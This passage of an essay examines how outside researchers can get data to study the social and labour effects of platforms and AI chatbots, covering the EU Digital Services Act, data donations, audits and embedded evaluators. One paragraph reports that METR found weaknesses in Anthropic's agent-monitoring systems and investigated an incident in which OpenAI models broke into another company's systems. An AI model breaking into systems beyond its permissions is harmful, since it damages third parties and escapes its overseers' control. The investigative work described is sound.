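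estimated slope ≈ true slope × true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

If half the variation in the exposure figures is noise, a simple regression will show only half the true effect. Facebook published the amount of noise, so researchers could correct their estimates, although the corrected estimates were less precise.

In September 2021, Facebook admitted that the dataset it had given researchers left out about half of its US users, those who hadn't engaged with enough political pages for the company to estimate their politics. Until then, the researchers couldn't correct for the omission because they didn't know about it. Suppose 6% of the included users clicked on a political story and 2% of the missing ones did. The dataset would put the figure at 6% when the truth was about 4%, and collecting more rows of the same data would not have fixed the error.

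Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, found the problem by comparing the dataset with a separate Facebook report on its most widely viewed content. Without that report, the error might have lasted much longer. Social Science One had largely settled who chooses the questions and who can stop publication, but nobody outside Facebook could count the users who should have been in the dataset.

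### What European law can compel

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some company data. Its strictest rules apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, those that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Under Article 40, researchers can request unpublished data from these services to study "systemic risks" in the EU. The detailed rules for these requests began to apply on 29 October 2025.

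Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they need the data. A national regulator vets the researchers and sends their request to the company. Within 15 days, the company can ask the regulator to change the request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. The company must suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides. Researchers have to publish their results free of charge, and the company has no right to approve them first.

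The European Commission has shown some willingness to enforce Article 40. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Two months earlier, it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were making access too hard. But those cases concerned publicly visible data, which a different paragraph of Article 40 covers, so they provide little evidence of how companies will respond to requests for private records. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report on a lecture by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS, calls Article 40 helpful but not a perfect solution.

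ChatGPT is now covered, because the Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* reports 159 million monthly users in the EU, well above the threshold of 45 million. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) discusses the legal question, which was whether a service that writes answers instead of listing links is a search engine. ChatGPT was still the only stand-alone chatbot on the Commission's list in October. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, so researchers can't yet have learned much through this route.

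Researchers' chances of getting data will depend on the subject. The Act counts serious harm to people's mental wellbeing as a systemic risk, along with threats to elections and to children, but it doesn't list job losses. A researcher who wants to study loneliness among ChatGPT users therefore has a much stronger claim than one who wants to study job losses among junior programmers.

OpenAI may also dispute what it has to hand over. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that the Act never defines "data", and that platforms tend to interpret the word as aggregated, anonymous figures in a format they have already chosen. If a researcher asked for individual usage histories and the regulator let the company provide weekly totals instead, the researcher would have little more than the published figures. Regulators could ask for the results of A/B tests, which would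 be more useful than totals and would not expose anyone's conversations. The Commission's rules give these results as an example of data that researchers may request.

A legal right to information also has limits when only a company understands its own records. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) describes an audit of Michigan's unemployment insurance system. The state agency relied on a private developer to answer data requests, and the agency failed to give the state's own auditors credible, complete and timely data.

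### Asking users instead of the company

Users can download their own ChatGPT history and give it to researchers. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to do this and collected 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. A program on each participant's computer removed names and contact details before the upload.

These histories allow checks that OpenAI's totals don't. The average participant had 162 conversations, but the median was only 60, so a count of conversations mostly reflects heavy users. If one person has 900 conversations and nine people have 10 each, that one person accounts for 91% of the conversations. Researchers with individual histories can give each person equal weight. The exports also include information about the model, which could help researchers separate a change in users from a change in the product.

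In all four countries, the share of conversations in which people expressed themselves, instead of asking for information or handing over a task, rose from a few percent to about a fifth or more. OpenAI's 2025 paper put the comparable figure at about 11% of messages worldwide. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong, because Roy Chowdhury and Garimella counted conversations instead of messages and their data extended later. Their participants were also unusual, since all were recruited from people who do small paid tasks online and two thirds were men.

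Their study still depends partly on OpenAI. They used the company's categories and its GPT-5-mini model to label conversations so they could compare their results with its published figures. They checked the labels against human judgements. They also searched for topics separately, without relying on those categories, and found uses that OpenAI's broad categories hide, such as translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan. But donors can still delete embarrassing conversations before exporting the rest, and people with the most to hide may not take part.

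Browser extensions can record what people see as well as what they type, and they allow experiments like the one that rearranged Google's results. Companies can make this research difficult. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were using an extension to collect the political advertisements shown to volunteers. Facebook said they had broken its data collection rules.

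Independent survey panels and government records can include people who don't use the product, whom a developer's records can't cover. For their Danish study, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers about chatbots and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours, without needing any developer's data. But official statistics often lack detail on who uses which AI product, and government surveys change too. In late 2025, the US Census Bureau broadened its regular question to businesses from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any part of the business. The reported rate of use then rose sharply, partly because the question had changed.

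In November 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired, retrained or decided not to replace because of AI.

Counting unfilled positions would be an improvement, since much of the evidence points to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. But employers would still decide what counts as "because of AI". New York State added a question about automation to its layoff notices in March 2025, and in the first months no employer answered yes. A year later, technology companies were blaming AI for nearly half of their announced layoffs. Employers may give investors and the government different reasons for layoffs. Such reports would be more useful if researchers could link them to payroll records and compare companies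 that adopted AI at different times.

### Evaluators that the developer doesn't choose

Several new laws and proposals would create independent verification organisations, licensed bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. California passed a law in September 2026 to certify such bodies, but it doesn't require any developer to use one. Illinois will require large developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028. These audits are about catastrophic risks, as are the two main proposals in Congress. Neither the Illinois law nor these proposals would require a developer to find out whether its chatbot makes people lonelier or takes work away from them.

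Kalkar and colleagues argue that verification should cover such everyday effects too. They propose that the evaluator write down its questions, methods and data needs before it starts. If the company refused a request, it would have to suggest an alternative, and an independent arbitrator would decide, much as a regulator does under Article 40. The evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't pass by withholding data.

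They also want a finding to apply only to the version that the evaluator examined. That is sensible, but if a developer releases four models in two months, any study of long-term effects would always be out of date. For impact studies, an evaluator might do more good by checking the records that other researchers rely on. It could confirm that a dataset includes every user it should, or that a register of product changes has no gaps. Such a check could have caught that half of Facebook's US users were missing from the data.

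The most intrusive proposal would put evaluators inside the company. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend giving them the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. The company could remove sensitive details from a report, but not unfavourable findings. The evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether the missing details affected their conclusions. These terms would limit the company's control over the report much more than a review for "appropriate context" does.

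METR has tried this twice in 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the systems that monitor AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which its models had broken into another company's systems. The investigators couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

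Both investigations concerned security, and Charnock and colleagues focus on how developers use AI internally, but a similar arrangement could help impact studies. An economist inside the company could learn which data exist and which analyses the staff have run but not published. That would address the worst weakness of the Meta election project, which its observer described as independence "by permission". But the economist would still need permission unless the law or a binding contract guaranteed their place.

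### Money is easier to replace than access

Evaluators who depend on a company have reason to please it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that didn't get the rating it wanted could go to another agency. To prevent this in AI, Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay compulsory fees into a common fund. A separate administrator would then choose and pay the evaluator.

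Two existing bodies show why the details matter. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta doesn't employ the board's members, but the board relies on the company to top up the trust. The US government and the motor industry fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, but committees independent of both choose and review its research. In 2000, the institute published a reanalysis confirming a link between air pollution and early death that industry groups had disputed. The institute is a better model for impact studies than a body that awards certificates, because it was set up to answer open questions.

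A common fund can replace a developer's money but not its data. A university or charity could provide the $115,000 that comes with a year in OpenAI's Exchange. Equitable Growth, a Washington research and grant-making organisation, has funded 12 scholars to study AI, workers and competition. But only OpenAI can supply ChatGPT's usage records. A researcher who needs those records for their next three papers has a reason to be careful not to displease OpenAI in the first, even if nobody there ever complains.

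*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who designed the evaluations in 12 African projects and three international testing exercises, and who controlled the computers, data, funding and models they needed. Evaluators who controlled the design but not the resources never had more than partial independence. In one exercise, Kenyan researchers wrote tests about fraud and translated material into Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran the models themselves.

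This result follows partly from how Adan and colleagues define independence. Evaluators must, among other things, be able to keep testing without risking their access, so those who borrow their resources will nearly always fall short. The study doesn't show that any of these evaluators softened a finding, but it describes the position of researchers in OpenAI's Exchange quite well, since they control the design while OpenAI controls the data.

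A company can reduce the pressure by promising access for a fixed number of years, whatever the researchers find, and by letting someone else decide on renewals. A legal right to the data would do more, because the company couldn't withdraw it. Personal ties would remain, because many evaluators used to work for AI developers or hope to. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers who warn that the two groups share friends and ways of thinking.

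### What no usage record contains

Suppose a researcher gets every ChatGPT conversation, along with pay data from tax records for users and non-users. Over a year, users' pay rose by 4% and non-users' pay by 2%. The researcher still doesn't know whether ChatGPT raised anyone's pay, because even complete records don't show what users would have earned without it. Ambitious people may be quicker to try ChatGPT, and their pay might have risen faster anyway.

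Developers regularly give randomly chosen users a new feature before everyone else. The most useful data for measuring social effects may be a list of who got the feature, who had to wait and on what dates, because it would give researchers a control group. The list would contain no conversations. The developer could send it to a national statistics office, which could link it to employment records in a secure room and release only the averages for each group.

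With 50,000 people in each group, about 80% of them employed, such a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.7 percentage point difference in employment. A single chatbot feature probably has a smaller effect, and most tests are too short to affect whether someone has a job. The same method would be more useful if developers combined many tests or measured outcomes that change faster, such as hours worked. The statistics office would also need a legal basis for linking the records.

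An embedded evaluator could help by arriving before a release, when the developer can still agree to give users access in random order and record when each gets it. An evaluator who arrives six months later can only look for whatever randomness the developer happened to create.

Even with a perfect list of this kind, the study would count work that users took from other people as a benefit. To detect that, the developer would have to release the feature to some whole labour markets before others. If it released the feature to everyone at once, access to its records afterwards can't make up for that.
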